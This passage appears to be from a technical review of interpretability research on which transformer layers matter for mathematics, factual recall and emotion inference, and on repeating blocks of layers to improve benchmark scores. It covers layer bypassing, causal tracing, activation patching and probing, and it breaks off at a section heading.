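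The negative correlation between a layer's necessity and its plasticity (how much fine-tuning changes it) weakens in larger models. It was only −0.06 in Qwen3-14B, although full fine-tuning gave −0.23, and the correlation was +0.07 in Qwen3-32B and +0.01 in Llama-3.1-70B. In the two largest models, necessity is still concentrated in the first layers. But fine-tuning Qwen3-32B heavily changes layers 4 to 6 as well as layers 60 to 63, so the necessity and plasticity rankings partly overlap. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because its most changed layers are still typically between 64 and 79, though layers 12 to 16 join them on school mathematics. Layer 0 remains as necessary as before in these models, despite the near-zero correlation.

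### Mathematics and factual recall

Nepal and colleagues bypassed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B one at a time and let the models write out their answers in full. On the math benchmarks GSM8K and the harder MATH500, removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, which has quiz questions that the models had to answer from memory, the largest drops were 10–30%. That range presumably leaves out the first layers, because the models couldn't produce coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or the first two layers in Llama.

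Layer 23 of Qwen is highly critical for mathematics but not for every task, since the model's factual recall remains fairly good without it.

The set of critical layers does carry over from one stage of training to the next. Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four, at every level of difficulty and in every category of problem. The base model therefore depended on them before any of the later training. This is good evidence that the critical layers are stable across training, though only for two model families of about 8 billion parameters. This result doesn't show whether a model relies on the same layers for other kinds of task, because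 it covers only mathematics.

Two sample answers suggest what the models lose when a layer is removed. The question asks how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the correct answer is 5. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly calculates a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and sets up the division 120/0.4, but gives the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama sets up 20/8 but gets 4 instead of 2.5. Both answers are fluent and follow a sensible plan, but get the arithmetic wrong. The critical layers may do something narrower than mathematical reasoning, though two examples prove little.

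Removing attention and the MLP block separately shows how much each contributes to the drop. At layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both contributed. At layer 18 of Llama, nearly all of the damage came from removing the MLP block. Abbes and colleagues ranked layers by how necessary their attention was, and again by how necessary their MLP block was. The two rankings agreed moderately in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.43. In Qwen3-8B the correlation was −0.03, so knowing that a layer's attention is critical is almost no help in predicting whether its MLP block is.

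Nepal and colleagues also found a sign of the critical layers in the residual stream. They clustered the stream vectors of all the tokens in a long mathematics prompt at each layer, then measured how closely the clusters matched those at layer 0. The match fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. These regions contain the critical layers, so the stream measurement and layer bypass identified the same part of each model. On a prompt of trivia questions, the match hardly changed. They present this as exploratory because it rests on one prompt per task, and the trivia prompt may have had less varied tokens.

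### Likelihood and written answers

Abbes and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B but found different critical layers. Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 15 or 18 badly hurt performance on mathematics problems, but neither is in the typical top six that Abbes and colleagues found (0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31). One likely reason is that the two groups scored the model differently. Abbes and colleagues used loss, which measures how probable the model finds given text, whereas Nepal and colleagues checked the final answers that the model wrote.

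In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) bypassed layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that the scoring method alone changed which layers looked critical. When they compared the likelihoods that the model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers were critical. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered its score substantially.

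The length of an answer may explain much of this. Suppose bypassing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%. Accuracy falls by the same amount on a one-step question, but from about 90% to 35% on a ten-step problem. The layer looks expendable on the short question and critical on the long problem, even though the damage per step is the same. Answer length could also partly explain the gap between mathematics and trivia. Nepal and colleagues had the models write their answers on both tests, but a quiz answer is much shorter than a worked solution.

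Song and colleagues then compared types of task. For retrieval, they had Llama-3.1-8B find the value that belongs to a given key in a list of pairs. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, and removing any later layer had almost no effect. The early layers also mattered most on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation. Removing them lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. On GSM8K, the layers that mattered most in Qwen3-8B were spread over the whole depth of the model. Removing layers 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

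They conclude from this that knowledge and retrieval are located in shallow layers and that reasoning depends on deeper ones. However, they scored knowledge and retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by written answers, so the type of task and the scoring method changed together. Given their MMLU result, the scoring method could account for much of the difference.

MathQA provides some evidence here because it is a mathematics test scored by likelihood. Its losses extended further into the middle layers than those on HellaSwag, which suggests that the task makes some difference. But the largest drop in accuracy was 6 points, far smaller than the losses on GSM8K. An experiment that scored retrieval, knowledge and mathematics in both ways would separate the effect of the task from that of the scoring method.

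In another comparison, Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions with and without a passage of supporting evidence. Removing a layer generally did less harm when the prompt included the evidence, especially in the middle and later layers. A layer's importance can therefore depend on what information the prompt supplies, even when the question stays the same.

Layer importance also looks slightly less stable after further training in this work. Removing deep layers harmed performance slightly less in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, than in the base model. Both models remained highly sensitive to the removal of early and middle layers.

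### Effects on later layers

Loss and accuracy both measure the end of the computation. Like Csordás and colleagues, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, instead skipped layers and recorded how later writes changed. If w_l is what layer l normally writes to the stream and w′_l is what it writes when an earlier layer s is missing, the disturbance is

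D(s, l) = |w_l − w′_l| / |w_l|

The value is 0 if layer l writes exactly what it did before, and 1 if the change has the same length as the original write.

Zhang and colleagues ran several versions of this test on mathematical and symbolic reasoning tasks. In the simplest, they skipped layer s throughout. In another, they skipped it only while the model processed the prompt and restored it for the answer, so any disturbance had to come from losing the information that the layer normally writes at the prompt's positions. In a third, they ran the model normally, subtracted w_s from the input of one later layer and recomputed only that layer. This shows whether the later layer responds to what layer s wrote directly, rather than through the layers in between.

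In all of these tests, the largest disturbances tended to come from skipping middle layers. This partly agrees with Csordás and colleagues, who found that later writes depend little on layers in the second half. It fits less well with the spike at layer 0. If bypassing layer 0 ruins the output, one would expect it to change the later writes a lot too. D differs from necessity because it includes every change in a write, whether or not the change affects the answer, so a middle layer could cause large changes that later cancel out. This may not be the whole explanation, and nobody appears to have computed both measures on the same model and questions.

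### A layer that everything passes through

A layer that is critical for every task may only prepare the input for later processing, or it may carry out a specific operation that many tasks need, such as comparing two quantities. In both cases, removing the layer would hurt performance across tasks.

Layer 0 looks like a case of preparation. Without it, layer 1 receives embeddings that contain no context, and every later layer works from damaged input. Abbes and colleagues express this by following the missing write w_l through the rest of the model. To a first approximation, its effect on the last stream vector is

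(I + J_last) … (I + J_(l+2)) (I + J_(l+1)) w_l

Each I passes the missing write along unchanged, and each J adds the change in a later layer's response. In a 32-layer model, the write of layer 0 goes through 31 of these steps and the write of layer 30 goes through one, so more of the computation depends on an early write. Early layers don't necessarily matter most, though, because later layers can shrink or cancel an effect as well as amplify it.

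State-space models are language models that process text with a running memory instead of the attention used in transformers. In four models of the Mamba type, layer 0 had an average of 19% of the total necessity, and only 7% in the largest. Abbes and colleagues argue that information about the input enters such models at every layer, so no single layer has to prepare it. They propose, but do not run, a more direct test, which is to build a transformer that receives the embedding again at every layer and see whether the concentration at the start weakens.

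If a layer performs an operation that several tasks share, removing it should harm every task that needs the operation and spare the others, and the model should still write fluently. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this pattern, since the model without it still writes fluently but gets sums wrong. However, Nepal and colleagues showed this only for mathematics.

Layer 6 of Qwen3-32B is harder to classify because it is on all ten lists but isn't one of the very first layers. Layer 6 is also among the typical top layers of Qwen3-14B and among the three that Song and colleagues single out in Qwen3-8B, so this may be a peculiarity of the Qwen3 family. Neither paper tests whether these models still write coherent text without the layer. The same question applies to layers 8 and 16 of OLMo, which are well inside the model and which Hinostroza and colleagues found critical on average over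 ten datasets.

The best sign of a general operation in the middle layers comes from a probe. Zhang and colleagues built short sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which are both ABBA. They trained a classifier to recognise the pattern from what a single layer writes, then tested it on sequences that shared no words with the training set. It worked best on the writes of middle layers. At about the same depth, a similar classifier had more trouble identifying the words themselves. The middle layers thus seem to write something about the pattern that doesn't depend on the words. The sequences are artificial, though, and a probe can't establish that the model uses this information. The experiment also doesn't show whether recalling a fact or recognising an emotion depends on the same writes.

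## Where factual recall and emotion are processed

Researchers have traced factual recall and emotion inference mostly in separate experiments. They usually attribute factual recall to MLP blocks in early layers and emotion inference to attention in middle layers. This suggests that the two tasks don't depend on the same small set of layers, but the experiments measured different token positions, which could explain part of the difference in depth.

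### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, apply the method to newer models. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher saves all activations and the probability of "Paris".
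2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". The noise is three times the standard deviation of subject embeddings in the dataset. The other embeddings stay as they were.
3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the researcher resets one activation to its clean value.

The effect of the restored activation is

IE = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

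Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.10, and restoring the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 5 raises it to 0.50. The indirect effect (IE) is the increase from restoration, here 0.40. The researcher repeats the restoration run for every layer and token position, and separately for the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, then averages the effects over many facts.

In the GPT models of the original work, MLP blocks in early layers stood out at the last token of the subject, the first position with access to the whole name. In the resulting account, MLP blocks at "Tower" add what the model associates with the landmark to the residual stream at that position, and attention at the final token, "of", later retrieves the part that answers the prompt. Some such transfer is unavoidable in a transformer, so an experiment was needed only to find which components supply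 the fact and at what depth.

### The same test in 17 models

Choe and colleagues traced recall in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models predicted correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP writes at the last subject token had the clearest effect. The MLP effect was most concentrated at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and at layer 3 of 16 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen models, early attention writes at the same position also had large effects, peaking at layer 4 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. DeepSeek's distilled models resembled the models they were built on, so the extra training seems not to have changed the pattern.

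Attention might matter at this position only because a name like "Eiffel Tower" has to be assembled from several tokens. To test this, the researchers built 100 prompts with single-token subjects. The Qwen models still relied on early attention more than the GPT models did. The researchers also could not explain the difference by MLP size, the number or type of attention heads, or vocabulary size.

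A second test gave a different result. It also restores the stream at the subject, but resets the output of one attention sublayer or MLP block to its corrupted value. Any benefit of the restoration that disappears depended on that output. Resetting the MLP block with the most concentrated effect removed 89% of the benefit in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 84% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while resetting attention removed only 11% and 8%. By this measure, the two models look alike, and both depend on MLP blocks. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention's role because information can reach the same position through other attention layers.

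They therefore ran a third test, in which they zeroed the writes of five consecutive attention sublayers or MLP blocks at the last subject token. They then measured what share of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention lowered this share substantially in most Qwen models. But it also did so in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where restoration had pointed to MLP blocks, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The score also measures how much the model associates with a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, not whether it names the right city. The evidence that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen is fairly good, but these tests don't show that Qwen stores its facts there.

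The depth of the main effects is more consistent across models than the type of component that produces them. At the last subject token, these effects are in early layers whether they come from attention or MLP blocks. Someone who measured only whole layers would get similar results for LLaMA and Qwen and might conclude that they recall facts in the same way. Here the coarse measurement hides a difference in mechanism between models rather than a layer that many tasks share.

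### Locating a fact and editing it

Choe and colleagues suggest that anyone editing facts in Qwen models should target attention more than MLP blocks. That recommendation needs separate evidence because, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found differences between where causal methods locate a fact and where an edit works. A layer's tracing score is therefore a poor guide to whether it is the best one to edit.

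This is less puzzling given that each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Tracing shows where the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris normally enters the computation. An edit can make the model answer "Rome" from a layer that normally contributes nothing about the tower's location, as long as later layers use what the edited layer adds. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model recalls the fact at that layer. For the same reason, a failed edit doesn't refute a tracing result.

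### Emotion at the final token

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* gives the most detailed account of the components that process emotion. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested ten chat models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 6,800 short descriptions of events. The people who wrote the descriptions also reported what they had felt, choosing from 13 labels that included "neutral". For example, someone who had baked a strawberry cobbler chose "pride", and someone whose housemate had attacked them with a knife chose "fear".

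The prompt gives two solved examples, then a new description, and ends with "Answer:". The researchers compared only the logits of the 13 labels, because the smallest model rarely produced the writer's label when it could choose any word. The models agreed with the writers at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing. For the rest of the analysis, Tak and colleagues kept only the descriptions each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. This makes sense for studying how the models succeed, but it limits the findings to cases each model handles well.

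They trained linear probes on the final token's residual stream, attention write and MLP write at every layer. Accuracy on the residual stream levelled off by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, and around the middle layers in the other models. A probe with one hidden layer did considerably better on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but its accuracy also peaked around layer 10. Some information about emotion is therefore present in earlier layers, in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

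The researchers then used activation patching. They took two descriptions with different emotions, copied activations at the final token from the first description's run into the second's, and counted how often the answer changed to the first description's emotion. They replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at once because replacing fewer had less effect, especially in larger models.

In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the residual stream had no effect in early layers and worked well from about layer 10 onwards. Patching attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching MLP outputs worked only in slightly later middle layers. The other nine models showed the same overall pattern. Tak and colleagues infer that attention in a few consecutive layers gathers emotional information from the description and brings it to the final token, where the following MLP blocks process it.

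Other results on Llama 3.2 1B support this. Removing attention at layer 10 alone clearly lowered accuracy, whether the researchers replaced its output with zeros or with a random vector of the same length. Removing attention after layer 10 made little difference, even at every token position. The attention weights also show that layer 9 was the first in which the final token attended mainly to emotionally important words, while attention in early layers went more to syntax.

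### Why patching the stream gives a different answer

Patching the stream and patching the attention writes give similar results in the early layers but different results in the late ones. At layer 14, copying the stream reliably changes the emotion, but copying the attention writes doesn't. Both results are correct because the stream accumulates information, as Tak and colleagues note, so copying it after layer 14 also copies whatever layers 9 to 11 wrote. Copying only the late attention writes leaves the earlier writes in place, along with the emotion they carry.

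Patching the residual stream makes layer 14 look as important for emotion as layer 10, but patching attention shows that the late layers mostly pass on a result computed earlier. This is direct evidence that patching the stream is a coarse measurement.

But the stream patch did find the important layers. Its success rate jumps near layer 10, where the attention patches work. In any curve of this kind, only the rise before the plateau is informative.

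Replacing a five-layer window also works differently for the stream than for attention. At the final token, replacing the stream after layers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 is the same as replacing it after layer 12 alone, because the last replacement overwrites the others. Success with the window centred on layer 10 therefore shows only that the emotion is in the stream after layer 12, which fits attention writes in layers 9 to 11 rather well. For attention, the window replaces five separate writes, and their effects can add up.

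A further experiment shows that an intervention on the stream can have a peak instead of a plateau. Psychologists use the word "appraisal" for a judgement about a situation that helps to determine the emotion, such as whether it is pleasant or who caused it. The researchers trained a linear probe for each appraisal, took its direction v_a, and removed the part that it shared with the other appraisals. They then added the remainder, z_a, to the stream:

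h ← h + β z_a / |z_a|

where β sets the strength. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, adding "pleasantness" produced more answers of "joy" and "pride". Early layers gave results that made little psychological sense, and late layers hardly responded. Adding the direction of an emotion itself worked much better after layer 9 than before it. This is what one would expect if the middle layers turn appraisals into an emotion, since an altered appraisal would then arrive too late once the emotion is settled. Tak and colleagues caution, though, that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model.

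### A control task with the same format

Tak and colleagues tested whether the middle layers are where information reaches the final token in any prompt of this form. They kept the same layout but asked for the first word of each description, so that the answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". They repeated the patching in Llama 3.2 1B, with windows of three layers and 200 pairs of prompts. Attention in the final layers now had the largest effect, and the effect was less concentrated.

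So layers 9 to 11 are not the only route an answer can take to the final token. This counts against the strongest version of the shared-layer claim, that the same layers decide the answer to every question. But the evidence comes from one control task in one small model, and copying a word is very different from recalling a fact.

Patching would also miss anything that layers 9 to 11 contribute to every first-word prompt, such as a signal that the answer should be a single word. Removing these layers during the control task would test for this. The patching result shows that information about the first word mostly arrives later, but it doesn't show that the middle layers are unnecessary.

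### How the prompt changes the depth

Another group had reported emotion in the early layers of Llama models, which seems to contradict the middle-layer result. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that the prompts caused the discrepancy. They trained probes for six emotions on five Llama and Gemma models, using four collections of texts and a copy of one collection with its emotion words masked. They gave the models each text with no instruction, with a question about its emotion, or with the question and two solved examples like those Tak and colleagues had used.

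In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe on the residual stream was tested on tweets with and without a question about their emotion. Without the question, accuracy peaked at 57% at layer 3 and fell to between 51% and 54% in most of the second half of the layers. With the question, accuracy was also 57% at layer 3 but kept rising to 81% at layer 25. Both tests used the same tweets and type of probe.

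Maheswaran and Desarkar explain this by what the model has to predict next. Later layers maintain and strengthen the emotion information when the model has to name an emotion, because the answer depends on it. If the model only has to continue the tweet, later layers can replace that information with something more useful for predicting the next word. Both results could be right, since the early-layer result came from texts without an instruction and the middle-layer result came from prompts with an instruction to name an emotion.

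Tak and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the wording of the prompt, but all of their templates ended with "Answer:", so they didn't test text with no task. Prompt length isn't the explanation either, because when Maheswaran and Desarkar lengthened the question to match the version with examples, accuracy in the later layers fell instead of rising.

A more serious disagreement concerns patching. Maheswaran and Desarkar patched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two models that Tak and colleagues also tested, using the prompt with solved examples. Patching attention or MLP writes had little success, even over five layers. Only patching the stream worked well, and they conclude that changing the model's answer essentially requires rewriting the stream in later layers.

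It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ. They used different sets of emotions and partly different texts, but shared one collection of descriptions. Larger models may spread the relevant writes over more than five layers. Replacing the writes from any five would then leave enough of the original emotion to keep the answer unchanged, while replacing the residual stream would replace all the earlier writes together. In that case, patching the stream would give a better estimate of how much information the final token carries than patching single components. For now, the evidence that a few attention layers are decisive is strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing a single layer also had a clear effect.

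### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model using only stream measurements. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions, after removing directions that also vary strongly in neutral text.

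Most of their analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They chose it as a working depth, not because they had measured a peak there. The similarities between emotion vectors were fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

The vectors did respond to different things at different depths. In one pair of prompts, a user reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feeling great. Early layers showed no clear difference at the number. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the dangerous dose, although the user's words were cheerful. In another pair, a couple's marriage has been going either well or badly, and the rest of the message, about their anniversary party, is the same. Early layers differed mainly at the word "good" or "hard", while late layers still differed over the text about the party.

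Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional content of the current words, while later layers encode the emotion that fits the context and the upcoming text. They also showed that the model uses these emotion vectors. They had it choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Adding the "blissful" vector across the middle layers while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The researchers stress that these results don't imply any subjective experience.

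This makes it harder to identify a single depth at which emotion is processed. A word's emotional tone may be readable at that word in an early layer, and the meaning of the whole situation only in a later layer. The model may then use either at another position.

### Comparing the depths

The table gives depth as the layer number divided by the number of layers. The figures are approximate because the studies define importance differently.

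| Task and source | Model | Token position | Component | Method | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Choe and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Last subject token | MLP block | Restoring after noise | 31% |
| Recall, Choe and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Last subject token | MLP block | Restoring after noise | 19% |
| Recall, Choe and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Last subject token | Attention | Restoring after noise | 14% |
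| Emotion, Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Final token | Attention | Patching | 56–69% |
| Emotion, Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Final token | Stream | Patching | From 63% onwards |
| First word, Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Final token | Attention | Patching | Final layers |
| Emotion without a question, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama-3.1-8B | Final token | Stream | Probe on tweets | Best from 9% |
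| Emotion with a question, Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama-3.1-8B | Final token | Stream | Probe on tweets | Best from 78% |
| Emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many positions | Stream | Averaged vectors | About 67%, by choice |

The closest comparison is in Llama 3.2 1B, although the emotion experiments used the instruction-tuned version. In these experiments, factual recall depends most on the MLP block around layer 3, while emotion depends most on attention around layers 9 to 11.

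However, the recall figure describes the subject's last token, while the emotion figure describes the end of the prompt. If recall has two stages, attention must still move information about the Eiffel Tower from "Tower" to "of". The layers that do this could also bring an emotion to the final token, in which case the two tasks would share layers. Emotion inference may likewise have an early stage that patching at the final token can't detect. Earlier layers have to work out what the description means, at the positions of its words, before attention can fetch emotional information from it. The early depth of recall and the middle depth of emotion may partly reflect which half of a similar process the researchers examined.

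The phrase "middle layers" is also too vague to establish an overlap. A five-layer window covers 31% of a 16-layer model. If patching works for windows centred on layers 9 to 11, they cover layers 7 to 13, or 44% of the model. Single-layer tests on Llama 3.2 1B narrow this down to around layer 10, but Tak and colleagues don't report that detail for any other model.

With windows this wide, two tasks could easily appear to share layers by chance. A 16-layer model has 12 windows of five consecutive layers. If each task had its largest effect in a random window, the two windows would share at least one layer in 88 of 144 cases, or 61%. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the figure is 22%. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B that are critical for mathematics, 15 and 18, are also in the middle of that model, but this proximity alone doesn't mean that arithmetic and emotion use the same computation.

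A fair comparison would patch the attention outputs at the final token for both tasks, in the same model and one layer at a time. If layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B carried both the city and the emotion, bypassing those layers would show whether both tasks need them. Patching single heads would show whether the tasks use the same heads within those layers.

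## Running a block of layers twice

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes running some of a model's layers twice instead of removing them, which sometimes improves the model's performance. He did much of the work on two gaming graphics cards by mid-2024 and published it on his blog in March 2026.

### How the scan works

Ng picks a start i and an end j. The model runs layers 0 to j − 1 as usual, then returns to layer i and continues to the last layer, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. With i = 2 and j = 7, a nine-layer model runs its layers in this order:

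0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

The weights stay the same, and the model gets no further training.

Suppose that a block of layers adds B(h) to the residual stream h that enters it. After two passes, the stream is

h + B(h) + B(h + B(h))

The last term is what the second pass adds. If it is close to zero, repetition changes little. If it is about equal to B(h), repetition only doubles the block's contribution. It could also contain something new that the block computes from the result of its first pass. Ng favours this third possibility and compares repetition to giving the model more time to think.

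Such a loop need not ruin the output, even though layer 2 never received the output of layer 6 during training. Layers only add to the stream, so its vectors at different depths have much in common. Ng also knew of Goliath-120b, a 2023 model that a hobbyist had assembled from overlapping ranges of layers in two versions of Llama 2 70B. The model passed the output of later layers to earlier ones and still worked.

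An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks, so Ng needed tests short enough to run on every one. The first has 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 18,228,885,506,341. The model must answer without any intermediate working and gets partial credit for a nearly correct number. The second uses scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a character would feel certain emotions.

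### Why a gain on both tests matters

If bypassing a layer harms two tasks, the layer may only have been preparing the input for later layers. A gain from repeating a block is harder to explain this way. Most arbitrary changes to a trained network make it worse, so a block that improves both arithmetic and emotional judgement when run twice is a good candidate for carrying out a process that both tasks use. Ng chose two very different tests for this reason.

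However, a gain from running a block twice doesn't show that the first pass was essential. The two tests also both require numerical answers with no working, so a block that helps the model produce well-formed numbers could raise both scores without contributing to arithmetic or empathy.

### Seven layers of Qwen2-72B

In Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, the best block to repeat for the two tests combined was layers 45 to 51. Repeating these seven layers added copies of their parameters, increasing the model's size from 72 to 78 billion parameters. Ng applied the change to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, where it took first place.

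The average score rose by 2.61%, and the largest gain was 17.72% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. These percentages are consistent only if they are relative changes. In points, the average rose from about 43.6 to 44.75, the MuSR score from 20.2 to 23.7, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 36.0 to 39.0. Scores on three other benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell by 1.7 points.

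The gains are modest, but Ng hadn't used any of the six benchmarks to choose the block, so these gains are better evidence of a general benefit than the scores on his own tests. They also make it less likely that running the block twice only helps with writing numbers.

Ng also tried repeating single middle layers, which almost always made the model worse. He concluded that the layers in a block work together like the steps of a recipe, so the model gains little from repeating one layer but gets a useful second attempt from repeating the whole block.

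### The scan of Qwen3.5-27B

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng repeated the scan on a newer model with 64 layers and searched far more widely. He measured 3,024 combinations of several blocks, then trained a model to predict the scores of two million other configurations so that he could test the most promising. He then retested 397 of the best configurations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios.

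Four configurations offered the best trade-off, meaning that no other was both smaller and better. Each was a single block of consecutive layers. The table gives their gains in points out of 100.

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +2.8 | +9.8 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +2.8 | +10.1 |

Ng takes this as support for a small, well-defined circuit around layers 30 to 34. Yet repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the largest EQ-Bench gain in the table, which doesn't fit the idea that a block works only as a whole. Repeating layers 31 to 33 is efficient, but layers 31 and 32 add almost nothing.

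The gain from repeating layer 33 also depends on the questions or the set-up. In an earlier sweep on the small tests, repeating any single layer raised the EQ-Bench score by at most 1.3 points, whereas repeating layer 33 gained 9.5 points on the larger set.

### Whether the same block helps both tests

The best blocks for arithmetic and EQ-Bench overlap in some models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the best block on the small tests was layers 24 to 34 for arithmetic and layers 29 to 33 for EQ-Bench.

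The developer xlayn applied Ng's method to other models and published a partial scan of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026). Phi-4's best blocks for different tasks also nearly coincide. But in *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2-RYS-Balanced*, hampsonw found that the best compromise in another 27-billion-parameter model helped arithmetic almost exclusively.

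| Model | Layers repeated | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24–34 (best for arithmetic) | +12.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29–33 (best for EQ-Bench) | +6.4 | +9.8 |
| Phi-4 | 6–10 (best for arithmetic) | +7.6 | +1.1 |
| Phi-4 | 6–9 (best for EQ-Bench) | +7.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwopus3.6-27B-v2 | 15–29 (best compromise) | +10.5 | +1.0 |

Looking only at the winning blocks overstates the agreement between tasks. Across all 38 blocks in the Phi-4 scan, the correlation between the change in arithmetic score and the change in EQ-Bench score is only about 0.3. Phi-4 already scored 94.5 on EQ-Bench, which left little room for improvement.

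Results from other models are evidence against a single block that helps across tasks. In GLM-4.7, Ng found that repeating a block that started at layer 35 and ended in the low to mid-40s strongly improved arithmetic but gave no gain on EQ-Bench. He also writes that in smaller models he never found a block that helped across tasks, although he could often improve one skill at the expense of another. *RYS on small language models* reports a similar result for Qwen3-0.6B, where repeating layers 10 to 12 gave a 6.3% gain in mathematics and no change on EQ-Bench.

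So in some models, but not all, repeating one block improves both skills. The best blocks also vary in position, beginning more than halfway through Qwen2-72B but in the first quarter of Phi-4.

### The replication on Devstral-24B

xlayn posted the best-known replication on 18 March 2026. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised the score on a logical deduction test from 0.22 to 0.76, on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 0.48 to 0.64 and on a programming test from 0.72 to 0.78. Each test had 50 questions.

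With so few questions, a score can easily change by chance. If p is the score and n the number of questions, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GSM8K, this gives

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.071 before repetition

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 50) ≈ 0.068 after repetition

Treating the two runs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.071² + 0.068²) ≈ 0.098 for the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.16 runs from about −0.03 to 0.35, so the 50 questions alone can't rule out that repetition had no effect.

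Both versions of the model probably answered the same questions, in which case a paired comparison would be more informative. The net gain is eight correct answers. If repeating the block corrected eight answers and spoiled none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it corrected 14 and spoiled six, that probability would be about 12%. The published scores are consistent with either case.

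The logical deduction gain of 0.54 is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even with only 50 questions. But the unmodified model scored only 0.22, when random guessing among the five options would score 0.20. That is strangely low for a model that solved about half of the GSM8K problems. It may have reasoned correctly but failed to give its answers in the required form, and repeating the layers may have fixed that. Formatting could also affect the GSM8K figures, which are "strict" scores that count only answers in a prescribed format.

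The original post claimed that nothing got worse. After running the full tests, xlayn commented that the GSM8K score had improved even more but that the model "lost a bit on the other categories". The comment gives no figures, and it's unclear whether logical deduction was among the losses.

### Choosing the best of many

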